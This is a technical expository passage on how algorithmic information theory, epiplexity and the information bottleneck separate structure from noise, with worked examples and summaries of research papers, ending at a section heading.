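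Bennett proves a version of the slow growth law, which states that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow string into a much deeper one. However, two shallow strings can be deep as a pair. Let x be deep and r random, and let y have a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 elsewhere. Then r and y each look random, so each is shallow, but anyone who has both can quickly recover x.

Depth depends more on the choice of universal machine than K does. One universal machine may take roughly the square of the time another takes, and Bennett says that depth is reasonably robust only for strings longer than a few thousand bits.

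### Depth and structure on one scale

Ay and colleagues found a close connection between logical depth and effective complexity, although the first is measured in steps and the second in bits. Suppose that a near-shortest program of m bits prints x within f(m) steps, for some function f that a short program can compute. Take the ensemble that gives equal probability to every string that programs of at most m bits print within f(m) steps. Describing this ensemble requires only m and f. Its entropy is at most about m, so its total information is close to K(x), and x is typical of it. The effective complexity of x is therefore only about log m.

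A string whose effective complexity is clearly above log m therefore has no near-shortest program that produces it within f(m) steps, even if f(m) is a tower of m exponents. The theorem requires a technical condition that most strings meet. For a million-bit string, the threshold is a few dozen bits plus constants. Below this threshold, the depth can be as small as the time needed to copy the string out, as it is for random bits. Ay and colleagues compare the jump in depth to a phase transition.

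This extends to an equivalence if the time limits can be uncomputable. Let B(k) be the longest time that any program of at most k bits runs before it halts. This is a version of the *busy beaver* function and grows faster than any computable function. For each k, take the length of the shortest program that prints x within B(k) steps. This length falls as k grows, until it reaches K(x). Semenov and colleagues report that the resulting curve matches, up to logarithmic terms, the length of the shortest two-part code whose model part has at most k bits. That length is the structure function plus k.

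Half of the argument is simple. If a set S containing x takes k bits to describe, a program can list S and pick out x. The description of S determines how long this takes, so the time can't be much more than B(k).

For the other half, suppose that a program of m bits prints x within B(k) steps. As in the construction of standard descriptions, we list the strings of complexity at most m in order of appearance and cut the list into blocks. If the block containing x takes i bits to describe, the two-part code has about m bits. Now run all programs of at most m bits for B(k) steps. Since x has appeared by then, the number of strings found agrees with the final number, Ω_m, in about the first i digits. These digits are incompressible and can be computed from B(k), which takes only about k bits to specify, so i is at most about k. The block is therefore a model of at most about k bits, as the theorem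 requires.

Antunes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sophistication. They convert depth from steps into bits by taking the length of the shortest program that runs at least as long. The converted depth agrees with sophistication and effective complexity, up to logarithmic changes in both the value and the allowance.

The conversion discards most of what interested Bennett. A program of a few dozen bits can count to 10^100, so any process with fewer steps than that has a converted depth near 0. A fossil and a broken pane of glass therefore have about the same converted depth. Depth in ordinary steps can tell them apart, but it is only a running time and doesn't identify which part of the description is structure.

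Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, shows that the converted depth of a pair is the larger of the depth of x and the depth of y given x. This matches Bennett's intuition about bacteria, since a second bacterium is shallow given the first. Bédard also shows that depth and sophistication differ when the computer receives auxiliary information, and that the size of the difference depends on how hard it is to extract halting information from that auxiliary information. Ordinary background knowledge contains little halting information, so the difference matters mainly in theory.

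The table compares the measures on strings of a million bits, with no constraints, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. The last string is the one whose shortest two-part code stays near a million bits until the model part reaches 500,000 bits. Its model contains the same information as the digits of Ω_500,000. Those digits alone would get the same values as random bits, because halting information affects the measures only when a short description takes a very long time to unpack.

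| String | K | Sophistication | Effective complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | about the time to print it |
| Random bits | 1,000,000 | near 0 | near 0 | about the time to print it |
| Digits of π | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | at most the time of a fast algorithm for π |
| String that encodes halting information | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | about B(500,000) steps |

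## Can structure be separated from noise with limited computation?

No algorithm can find the minimal sufficient statistic of every string, and in practice it is harder to approximate than K. Any file compressor gives an upper bound on K(x), and a better compressor gives a tighter one. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) points out that estimating sophistication means solving two linked search problems, one over models and one over ways of picking the data out of each model. Progress on either can move the estimate up or down.

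An exact answer would often be uninformative anyway, because nearly every object that a simple random process produces has an almost empty model part. This may not hold if models are allowed only tightly limited computation, and Aaronson and colleagues note that versions with such limits are also the only ones anyone could hope to compute.

### Removing specks from a picture

Suppose interference has flipped 500 of the 10,000 pixels in a black-and-white picture. A two-part code can describe the received picture by giving a cleaned-up version and a list of the pixels where the two differ. The list takes about 2,860 bits. Moving one speck from the list into the cleaned-up version would add about 13 bits to state its position but shorten the list by only about 4, so the shortest description leaves the speck in the list. A line of 20 pixels takes about 27 bits to state by its end points. Leaving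 it out would lengthen the list by about 84 bits, so the shortest description keeps the line in the cleaned-up version.

This is the Hamming-ball version of the structure function. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, Steven de Rooij and Paul Vitányi tested the general approach on real data. Classical rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits it takes to describe something to a given accuracy, requires the probabilities of the source. They instead worked with individual objects from several domains and used standard compression programs in place of K. The search is difficult because a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels has 2^10,000 possible cleaned-up versions. Their search methods were slow, but they observed good denoising and compression.

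However, the compressor determines which structure is kept. A compressor with no short code for lines would need about 205 bits to state the line's 20 pixels separately, but only 84 bits to list them as errors, so the shortest description would erase the line as noise.

### Cream in a cup of coffee

Cream and coffee are simple to describe when separate or fully mixed, but not while they are mixing. Aaronson and colleagues simulated this on a square grid, starting with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In their interacting model, each step swaps one neighbouring pair of unlike particles. In the non-interacting model, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number can share a cell.

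They first tried to build real two-part codes. A method that stores repeated symbols in a codebook gave noisy results with no trend, perhaps because it ignored the grid's two dimensions. A code that stored a smoothed picture and then its differences from the original produced artefacts. They settled for a simpler procedure that replaces each cell with the average of the square around it, sorts the averages into "mostly coffee", "mixed" and "mostly cream", and compresses the result with gzip. They used the size of this compressed file to estimate complexity and the compressed size of the original grid to estimate entropy.

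Entropy rose throughout, while complexity rose and then fell. Maximum complexity grew roughly in proportion to the side length of the grid. Maximum entropy grew in proportion to the grid's area, and the time taken to reach maximum complexity grew roughly in proportion to the area too.

The non-interacting model showed the same rise and fall in measured complexity, although Aaronson and colleagues proved that it never becomes complex. Its particles move independently, so every cell in a row has the same expected amount of cream, and in large enough squares the actual amounts stay close to the expected ones. Someone who knows the grid size and the number of steps can therefore calculate the smoothed picture, apart from small corrections. For a grid 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, those two numbers take about 20 bits to write down.

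They traced the false complexity to sorting cells into categories. Where a smooth gradient crosses the border between two categories, tiny fluctuations put neighbouring cells in different categories, and gzip has to record each one. With seven categories and a correction that moved a cell to its row's majority category if it was only one category away, the bump almost disappeared from the non-interacting model but remained in the interacting one.

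The correction relies on knowing that the liquids start in horizontal layers. The smoothing is also a choice. Aaronson and colleagues defend it by noting that particles interact with their neighbours and that people see large features more easily than small ones. The size of a compressed file is only an upper bound on complexity, so the experiment doesn't prove that the interacting cup ever becomes complex. They left proving this as an open problem.

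### A score for human-readable messages

Smoothing fixes the model in advance, without checking whether the whole description is short. In *Local Compositional Complexity*, Mahon (2025) instead searches for a short two-part code and then counts only the length of the structured part. He intends this score to be high for speech, writing and photographs but low for noise and repetition.

For text, the program checks whether the total description would be shorter if a codebook stored a repeated substring once and a new symbol replaced each occurrence. If so, it makes the replacement, and it continues until no replacement shortens the description. A codebook entry can contain other symbols, so the entries form a tree. For example, the entry for "the cat" can contain the symbols for "the" and "cat". Any original characters that remain go into the data part. The score is the length of the codebook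 plus the length of the string of symbols that refers to it.

For Wikipedia articles, Mahon used the first 7,500 characters.

| Text | Score (bits) | Data part (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 14,637 | 9,394 |
| German Wikipedia | 14,718 | 9,654 |
| Irish Wikipedia | 13,513 | 8,647 |
| Five English words in random order | 5,822 | 0 |
| Ten random characters, repeated | 29 | 0 |
| Random characters | 0 | 46,802 |

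The ranking is sensible, but the fourth row shows a flaw. The codebook for the five words takes only 20 bits. The other 5,802 bits record the random choice of each word, yet the score treats them as structure. The equivalent mistake in the coin record would be to treat the 913-bit position as structure along with the 10-bit count.

For pictures, the program groups similar pixels, then similar patches of pixels, and so on. Photographs scored about 500,000 bits and random pixels scored 384. A picture that is half black and half white could be described with a few numbers, but it scored 186,000 bits, with another 8 million in the data part, so the code is evidently far from the shortest description.

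The most striking test used the 1,679-bit message broadcast from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974. Arranged in 73 rows of 23 pixels, the message shows simple shapes, including a human figure. Mahon scored it at many widths, padding it with random bits where necessary. The correct width scored highest, followed by the width one pixel narrower, at which the figures are slanted but still recognisable. Nearly all the others scored less than the maximum for a random picture. The highest score was over 9,000 bits, more than five times the length of the message, because the method encodes each pixel as a 32-bit number. The test therefore supports the ranking of the widths, but the score doesn't measure how much structure the message contains.

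Mahon does not prove that the score always detects messages, and doubts that a proof is possible without a formal account of what a human-readable message is. He wants the score to ignore regularities that no person would notice. In one example, a rule that uses five prime numbers turns seven integers into a 250-character string that looks random. The string has a short description, but by his standard it should get a low score.

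### Limiting the time a model can take

None of these methods accounts for how much computation an observer has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows that sophistication can't be given a time limit simply by replacing K(x) in its definition with the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. A universal computer that stops after t steps could then serve as the model for every string, much like the time-limited machine of Bloem and colleagues.

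The paper instead requires the model to assign probabilities. A model is a program P that can, within T steps, both produce a random sample and calculate the probability of any given string. Let X be a random variable, usually a whole dataset of many samples. Among all such programs, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over X. The *epiplexity* of X is the length of P*. The second term is its *time-bounded entropy*, the average length of the data part. The time-limited computer no longer works as a universal model, because finding the probability it gives to a string would mean running an enormous number of inputs.

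A pseudorandom generator shows the effect of limiting computation. It is a program that stretches a short random seed of, say, 256 bits into a much longer string of, say, a million bits. By definition, no test that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the seed's length) can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The output has at most 256 bits of entropy, and a short program containing the seed prints it quickly. But for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to a constant.

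The proof uses a good model as a test of randomness. Under any one model, at most 2^(n−t) strings can have a probability of 2^(−(n−t)) or more, so the chance that a random string of n bits is one of them is at most 2^(−t). With t equal to 20, that is less than one in a million. If a fast model gave the generator's outputs such high probabilities noticeably more often than that, calculating the probability would distinguish them from random strings. The argument assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

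Limited computing power can also increase the amount of structure. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies at each step according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. This rule produces static blocks, patterns that oscillate, and "gliders" that travel across the grid. An observer with enough time can predict a distant future state with a short program that applies the rule repeatedly. An observer without that time can do better than guessing by learning to recognise these patterns, their speeds and the results of their collisions. That takes a longer program, and larger grids have more patterns to learn.

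| Data | Observer with too little time | Observer with enough time |
|---|---|---|
| A million bits from a 256-bit seed | No structure, about a million bits of noise | A short generator program, 256 bits of noise |
| A distant state of the Game of Life, given the first state | A catalogue of patterns and collisions, plus whatever it fails to predict | The rule, no noise |

"Enough time" in the first row could mean trying up to 2^256 seeds. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports an experiment on a system similar to the Game of Life, but doesn't prove that the Game of Life itself behaves as the second row suggests.

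### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs that run in time T, so the paper considers only neural networks. Large networks have far more weights than they need for a small dataset, so the size of the stored weights would overstate the amount of structure. The paper instead measures how much information the network absorbs in training.

The quick estimate uses the *loss*, the number of bits the network needs to encode each new piece of data before training on it. The estimate is the total amount by which the loss exceeds its final value, or the area between the loss curve and its final level. If a network needs 5 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) for the first million tokens, 4 for the second million and 3.5 after that, the estimate is 1.5 million plus 0.5 million, or 2 million bits. The estimate is small for random data, because the loss never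 falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

The same subtraction works for the switching record. Predicting its steps with Laplace's rule took about 474 bits, and encoding them with the best fixed rate took about 469. The 5-bit difference is the length of the model part in the two-part code. A one-part code has no separate model part, but the subtraction gives an estimate of one.

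For networks, the estimate is only heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give an upper bound, and there may be no program of the estimated length that produces the network within the time limit.

A stricter method, *requential coding*, constructs an explicit code for the trained network. A teacher network generates synthetic data, and a student network trains on it. Any typical sample from the teacher will do, so sending one takes only about as many bits as the divergence between teacher and student, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's data with the student's predictions instead of the teacher's own. The receiver repeats the student's training and ends up with the same network. The total number of bits is small if the teacher stays only slightly ahead of the student.

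The quick estimate is typically several times larger than the strict one, but the two usually rank datasets in a similar order. The strict method takes 2 to 10 times as long. Both estimates depend on the network architecture and training method, so they could miss a much shorter program that no such network finds. Theory does little to rule this out. If certain cryptographic functions exist, some data provably have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, but this bound is far below the estimates for natural data.

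### Cellular automata

The simplest cellular automata are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* trained networks on 100 million tokens of examples to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead.

Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the network soon learned to predict, so epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were both low. Under rule 30, the loss never improved, so the data had maximal time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54, which produces gliders, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high. With unlimited time, all three datasets would have a model part of nearly the same length and no noise, since the first row determines the last.

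A further test on rule 54 produced the pattern that the Game of Life suggests. Some networks predicted the final row directly, and others worked through the intermediate rows. At low computing budgets the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because they were learning more about gliders and collisions. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped sharply.

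A limited observer can need more structure to predict data than the program that generated the data contains. In another experiment, a random Markov chain on eight symbols produced each sequence of 512 symbols, and the network received the transition probabilities for only some of the symbols. To predict what followed the other symbols, it had to infer the missing probabilities from the sequence itself. The generating program only looks up probabilities, so it contains no method for inferring them. Epiplexity was higher when some of the probabilities were missing than when all or none were, because the network then had to learn both to look up the given probabilities and to infer the missing ones.

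### Order and transfer

The order in which two things are described doesn't affect their total description length under Shannon's entropy or, up to small terms, under K, but it can when computation time is limited. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product, so predicting the product and then the primes is harder than predicting the primes and then the product.

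*From Entropy to Epiplexity* tested this on a large collection of chess games. One version of the data listed the moves and then the final position, which can be computed directly from them. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer how the game might have reached it. With enough computing power, the second version had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, but with little computing power the two versions did not differ.

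The researchers then gave both networks extra training on two new tasks. The networks were about equally accurate at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the one that had seen positions first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, and by how much. This fits the idea that it had learned more about positions. But this is a single comparison, the networks differed on only one of the two tasks, and the paper warns that structure helps only if it is relevant to the new task.

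In a comparison of natural data, English web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three, and more than 99% of the information in the images was random. Mahon also finds more structure in text than in images, but classes about 60% of the description of English text as structure. Much of the disagreement arises because Mahon's score includes the record of which pieces occur and in what order, whereas epiplexity includes only the program that predicts them.

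The epiplexity of a given source also varies with the computing power and data available. The paper combines its quick estimate with published formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and training data. With typical values for language, ten times as much computing power raises the estimate by about 55% when computing power is scarce. When it is plentiful, ten times as much data raises the estimate about fivefold. The estimate also increases when a network learns more slowly, so a high value may reflect inefficient learning rather than rich data.

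A similar problem affects a test with language models of 1.3 billion parameters. Favouring training data on which the loss was falling fastest improved results on other tasks and raised the estimate of epiplexity. But this method tends to enlarge the area under the loss curve, so the higher estimate is weak evidence that epiplexity explains the improvement.

### One observer or a class of observers?

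Epiplexity depends on the data, the reference machine and the time limit T, but not on what an observer cares about. Two observers with the same limit and the same background knowledge have the same epiplexity for a dataset, even if one is a doctor and the other a regulator. The result about pseudorandom generators is broader, because it holds for every polynomial-time observer. In this theory, the line between structure and noise is relative to a class of observers. Background knowledge helps define the class, since someone who has the seed sees no noise in the generator's output, even without a faster computer. The estimates apply to a much narrower class, networks of a particular kind trained in a particular way.

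How much this matters depends on whether real observers fall on both sides of a threshold like the one for rule 54. For text and images, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* argues that they don't. A short program might reproduce such data by simulating physics, but running it would probably take more computation than any physically possible observer could perform. All real observers would then need the longer kind of model, though those with more computing power would find more structure.

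Agreement on the amount of structure still doesn't guarantee agreement on concepts. The definition selects one best program for the whole class, but a very different program might be only a few bits longer, and changing the reference machine could reverse their order.

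## How does the information bottleneck decide what is relevant?

The *information bottleneck* compresses one variable, X, while keeping the information that X contains about a second variable, Y, which someone has to choose in advance. Unlike epiplexity, it depends on what the observer wants to know and not on the observer's computing power.

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) uses speech as an example. A sound recording takes far more bits than a transcript of the words. If Y is the transcript, a good summary of the recording keeps the words and drops the voice, but if Y is the speaker's identity, it keeps the voice and can drop most of the words.

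Their method looks for a summary T, computed from X alone and possibly with some randomness, that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

Here I(X;T), the mutual information between X and T, is the number of bits the summary keeps about X, and I(T;Y) is the number it keeps about Y. The number β sets how many bits about X are worth keeping for one more bit about Y. When β is 0, the best summary puts every value of X in one group, and when β is very large, it keeps every detail that helps predict Y.

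### Four kinds of seed

Suppose a box contains equal numbers of seeds of four varieties, A, B, C and D, which germinate with probability 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. X is a seed's variety and Y is whether it germinates. Stating the variety takes 2 bits. Half the seeds germinate, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the variety reduces this to 0.469 bits, so the variety provides 0.531 bits of information about germination.

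Merging A with B and C with D halves the description of X to 1 bit and keeps all 0.531 bits about Y, because A and B germinate equally often, as do C and D. Merging A with C and B with D also gives a 1-bit summary, but it keeps no information about Y, because half the seeds in each group germinate.

Tishby and colleagues show that the best summary satisfies three equations at once:

p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x), summed over x

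p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t), summed over x

p(t|x) = p(t) · 2^(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x)

The top line gives the size of each group, and the middle line gives the group's germination rate, averaged over its members. The bottom line gives the probability that a seed of variety x goes into group t, and Z(x) makes these probabilities add up to 1. D is the divergence, here the average number of extra bits needed to encode a variety's outcomes with the group's germination rate instead of the variety's own. A seed is therefore more likely to go into a group whose germination rate is close to its variety's.

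Each equation depends on the others, so the algorithm starts with a guess and applies them in turn. In an example with β = 3, the first guess puts A and B seeds into group 1 with probability 60%, and C and D seeds with probability 40%. The germination rate is then 58% in group 1 and 42% in group 2. With these rates, the probability that an A or B seed goes into group 1 rises to 68%. Further rounds raise it to 81%, 93% and 98%, and it settles at 99.4%.

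The algorithm always converges, but not necessarily to the best solution. If every seed starts with a 50% chance of going into either group, both groups have the same germination rate and the probabilities never change.

As β falls, the groups become less reliable until they disappear.

| β | Chance that a seed goes into the wrong group | Bits kept about variety | Bits kept about germination |
|---|---|---|---|
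| Very large | near 0 | 1.00 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.95 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.70 | 0.407 |
| 1.6 | 29% | 0.13 | 0.081 |
| Below 1.56 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Each bit kept about the variety gives at most 0.64 bits about germination. When β is below 1/0.64, or about 1.56, that is too little to justify keeping any information about the variety, so the best summary puts every variety in a single group. Larger problems can have many such thresholds. Tishby and colleagues describe raising β gradually, so that groups split one after another and form a hierarchy from coarse to fine.

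### Sufficient statistics and rate-distortion theory

When β is very large, the summary is a minimal sufficient statistic in the probabilistic sense. For example, if X is a record of coin tosses and Y is the coin's unknown bias, the number of ones is such a statistic.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, explain that the bottleneck relaxes the notion of a sufficient statistic by allowing the summary to be random and to lose some information about Y. Exact sufficiency is sensitive to small differences. If the four germination rates were 0.90, 0.89, 0.11 and 0.10, no two varieties would be equivalent, and a sufficient statistic would have to keep all 2 bits. The bottleneck can still merge A with B and C with D, which saves 1 bit about the variety and loses only about 0.0002 bits about germination.

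Rate-distortion theory also allows a summary to lose information, but it requires a measure of how bad each error is, such as the number of wrong pixels when the aim was to remove specks from a picture. Tishby and colleagues object that choosing this measure amounts to choosing which features matter, and that nobody knows the right measure for speech. In the bottleneck, choosing Y replaces choosing a measure of error. The divergence D serves as the measure without having to be assumed, because the information that T loses about Y, I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), is exactly the average of D. Choosing Y is often easier, since people have transcripts of speech but no formula for how much each distortion of a sound matters.

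The link to coding also explains why a summary that puts seeds into the wrong group at random can be useful. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe a sender who sees X and sends a message to a receiver, who has to assign probabilities to Y. If the receiver gave probability p to the outcome that occurred, the error is log 1/p bits. The bottleneck then gives the shortest possible message for each average error, provided the sender encodes long sequences together.

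If the sender has only 0.70 bits per seed, stating the correct group for 70% of the seeds and omitting the rest would give the receiver about 0.37 bits of information on germination per seed. Encoding thousands of seeds together, with about 5% in the wrong group, gives 0.407 bits. Hans Witsenhausen and Aaron Wyner had studied essentially the same optimisation problem in 1975, for a different purpose.

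### When X determines Y

The trade-off for the seeds is smooth because germination is uncertain. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that this smoothness disappears when X determines Y, as when every photograph in a collection has exactly one correct label. Every bit the summary keeps can be about the label until the summary identifies the label completely, and further bits add no information about it. A graph of I(T;Y) against I(X;T) is therefore a diagonal line followed by a flat one.

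The best summary is at the corner of the graph, where T is the label, for every β above 1, and is empty for every β below 1. At exactly 1, all the summaries on the diagonal are equally good, so varying β can't trace out the compromises in between. The problem is nearly as bad when a small fraction ε of the labels is uncertain, because the best summaries then stay within about ε log(1/ε) of the corner.

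Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the compression term, which in the notation used here means minimising I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y). On the diagonal, where both information terms equal r bits, this is r² − βr, which is smallest when r is β/2. With ten equally common labels, which take 3.32 bits, a β of 2 selects a 1-bit summary and a β of 4 selects a 2-bit one. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) proves that any increasing, strictly convex function of I(X;T) can replace the square.

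They tested both objectives on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a neural network that summarized each image in two numbers. The original objective produced only three kinds of solution. The network either didn't compress the images, formed ten tight clusters, or put everything in one cluster. With the squared objective, the number of clusters fell gradually as the pressure to compress increased.

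However, the clusters had no obvious meaning. In one run, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared a third. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. All these solutions were about equally good, because any summary that merges whole labels lies on the diagonal. Similarly, if the labels in a set of photographs are equally common, merging border collies with teapots gives exactly the same score as merging them with golden retrievers.

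Even a summary that gives the correct label half the time and a fixed symbol otherwise would be optimal for its size. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that finding useful summaries generally requires a criterion besides the bottleneck.

The bottleneck treats two inputs as similar if they lead to similar probabilities for Y. If each input's label is certain, all the classes are equally different. A less certain Y might make some classes more similar than others. If Y were the name that people gave a photograph after a brief glimpse, collies and retrievers would have similar probabilities because people would sometimes confuse them. The grouping would then depend on human confusions as well as the photographs.

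### Predicting the future from the past

Some problems seem to have an obvious choice of Y. For data that arrive over time, X can be the past and Y the future. *Computational mechanics*, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, sorts pasts into *causal states*. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Despite their name, causal states are defined by prediction, not by the effects of interventions.

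The record that switches symbols 90% of the time has two causal states, because only the last symbol helps predict what comes next. Storing the state takes 1 bit and gives 0.531 bits of information about the future, the same figures as for the two groups of seeds.

*Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) argued that the bottleneck should produce causal states as β goes to infinity. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) proved this for time series. Compression has to keep some weight, however small, because otherwise the complete past is as good a summary as the causal states.

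Still and colleagues ran the algorithm on four artificial processes with known probabilities, using the last three symbols to predict the next two.

| Process | Bits in the last three symbols | Bits in the states found | Bits about the next two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011, repeated | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random, but never two 0s in a row | 2.25 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Random, but 1s come in blocks of even length | 2.59 | 1.48 | 0.29 |
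| Two random bits, then a bit that says whether they differ | 2.98 | 2.98 | 0.23 |

In the second row, only the last symbol matters, so the algorithm could discard 59% of the information in the past. In the third row, longer pasts would reduce the 1.48 bits to 0.92. If the last three symbols are 111, the observer can't tell whether the current block has an even or odd length so far, so the algorithm needs an extra state.

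In the last row, the best prediction requires the whole past and yields only 0.23 bits about the future, but a summary about a third as long gives half of that. In the first row, the past determines the future and the trade-off lies on the diagonal, where each bit about the future requires a full bit about the past. This deterministic case is the least favourable for compression.

When the probabilities are estimated from a short sample, chance patterns look predictive and the algorithm finds too many states. Still and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the error, about 0.023 bits per state for a sample of 100 symbols. With the correction, they recovered two states for the second process and three for the third, the same numbers as when the probabilities were known.

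In MDL, the model part of the description grows with the logarithm of the sample size, even for a fair coin. When the probabilities are known, the information bottleneck finds a single state for the coin, which takes 0 bits. This comparison is a little unfair to MDL, which has to encode the coin's bias, whereas the bottleneck takes the probabilities as given.

### Probabilities instead of programs

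The algorithmic theory applies to a single object, but the bottleneck needs a joint probability distribution for X and Y. Still and colleagues can work with a single record only because they cut it into many overlapping pairs of pasts and futures and assume that the process doesn't change over time.

The bottleneck also leaves out the length of the rule that sorts values into groups. Sophistication would count every bit of a program that separates the seeds A and B from C and D. In the bottleneck, a division into two equal groups takes 1 bit whether the rule is "count the ones" or an arbitrary list of a million strings. This avoids the problems that universal models and halting information cause in the algorithmic theory. However, a bottleneck summary can be short in bits even when its rule is impossible to state briefly, and a grouping that nobody could explain how to apply would be an odd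 sort of concept.

### Is there a neutral choice of Y?

Suppose that seeds A and C grow into red flowers, and B and D into white ones. A gardener who cares only about colour would merge A with C and B with D, the grouping that was useless for predicting germination. A gardener who cares about both colour and germination needs to keep all four varieties separate. Likewise, the regulator who wants a recovery rate and the doctor who asks about patient 412 would choose different Ys for the same trial record and get different summaries. The choice of Y determines what counts as noise, though the mathematics is the same for everyone once Y is fixed.

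Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues accept this in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014) and build purpose into their theory. The scientist specifies which observable to predict, how to measure accuracy and how much each future time matters. The best high-level description balances accuracy against the computation and measurement it requires. If the observable is a flock's centre of mass, for example, the positions of individual birds matter only if they help to predict it.

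Crutchfield and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, reply that computational mechanics had already solved the problem of subjectivity. If the target is the whole future of the process, the causal states are the unique minimal sufficient statistic for predicting it. Anyone interested in a particular feature of that future can calculate its prediction from the causal states.

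This is a strong argument for causal states as a common starting point, since they are enough for every purpose that concerns only the future of the process. But *What Is a Macrostate?* defines causal states for a time series of observables, so they depend on what someone chooses to record. A record of the flock's centre of mass can have very different causal states from a record of every bird.

The amount of information worth keeping can also depend on whether the goal is to predict the future or reconstruct the past. *The Past and the Future in the Present* (2010) distinguishes predictive causal states from retrodictive ones, which summarise the future to reconstruct the past. Suppose the past takes one of three equally likely values, and the next symbol is then 1 with probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. The best prediction requires distinguishing all three past values, which takes 1.58 bits,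 but the best reconstruction of the past requires only the next symbol, which takes 1 bit.

Causal states are also neutral only because they keep everything that helps prediction, however slightly. Shalizi and Crutchfield consider the bottleneck's linear trade-off and its value of β ad hoc and prefer causal states for representing the structure of a natural process. But most useful abstractions discard some predictive information, and the bottleneck counts every bit of it equally. If a severe storm strikes on one day in a thousand, whether it strikes has an entropy of only 0.011 bits a day, so a summary of the weather could ignore such storms and lose almost nothing by this standard.

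Letting Y be the rest of the world does not avoid the choice, because Y then depends on where we draw the boundary of the object. Observers who divide the world into objects differently would still get different summaries. This Y also keeps a great deal that nobody would call an abstraction, because a feature is relevant if it tells us anything about something else. Only details that leave no trace elsewhere are ruled out. The two halves of Bennett's smashed glass match atom by atom, so the exact shape of one broken edge tells us about the other half and counts as relevant. Light and air carry traces of countless other details, which makes those relevant too.

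## Do neural networks learn by compressing their inputs?

The information bottleneck requires someone to choose Y, and in much of machine learning Y is already chosen. When people train a neural network to name the objects in photographs, X is the photograph and Y is the correct label. If training solved the bottleneck problem, the network's inner layers would be good summaries of the photographs without anyone having to design them. Naftali Tishby, who helped invent the bottleneck, thought this was roughly what happened. Others disputed his evidence, largely because they disagreed about how to measure the information in a layer.

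### Layers as summaries

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer is a row of *neurons*, and each neuron computes a number, its *activation*, from the activations in the previous layer. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) treats each layer as a summary T of the input X. A layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, so later layers can't recover information that an earlier one has lost. This means neither I(X;T) nor I(T;Y) can rise from one layer to the next.

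Each layer is therefore a point on the *information plane*, a graph with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. The bottleneck's best trade-offs form a curve on this plane, and no layer can lie above it. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed judging networks by how close their layers come to the curve, and likened moving to a deeper layer to lowering β.

Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that compression is necessary for *generalisation*, meaning good performance on inputs outside the training data. Their argument uses an existing theorem about estimating information from a sample. If a summary takes K different values, there are L possible labels and the sample has n examples, the estimate of the summary's information about the label can be wrong by an amount of order K·L/√n. They took K to be about 2^I(X;T), so each extra bit that a layer keeps about the input doubles the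 possible error.

With two labels and 3,482 examples, and ignoring the constant in the theorem, the bound on the error is about 0.14 bits for a layer that keeps 2 bits about the input. For a layer that keeps 12 bits, the bound is about 139 bits, which guarantees nothing because the label contains only 1 bit. That layer may still generalise well, so the theorem shows that compression is sufficient to guarantee a small error, but not that it is necessary for good generalisation.

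### Fitting, then compression

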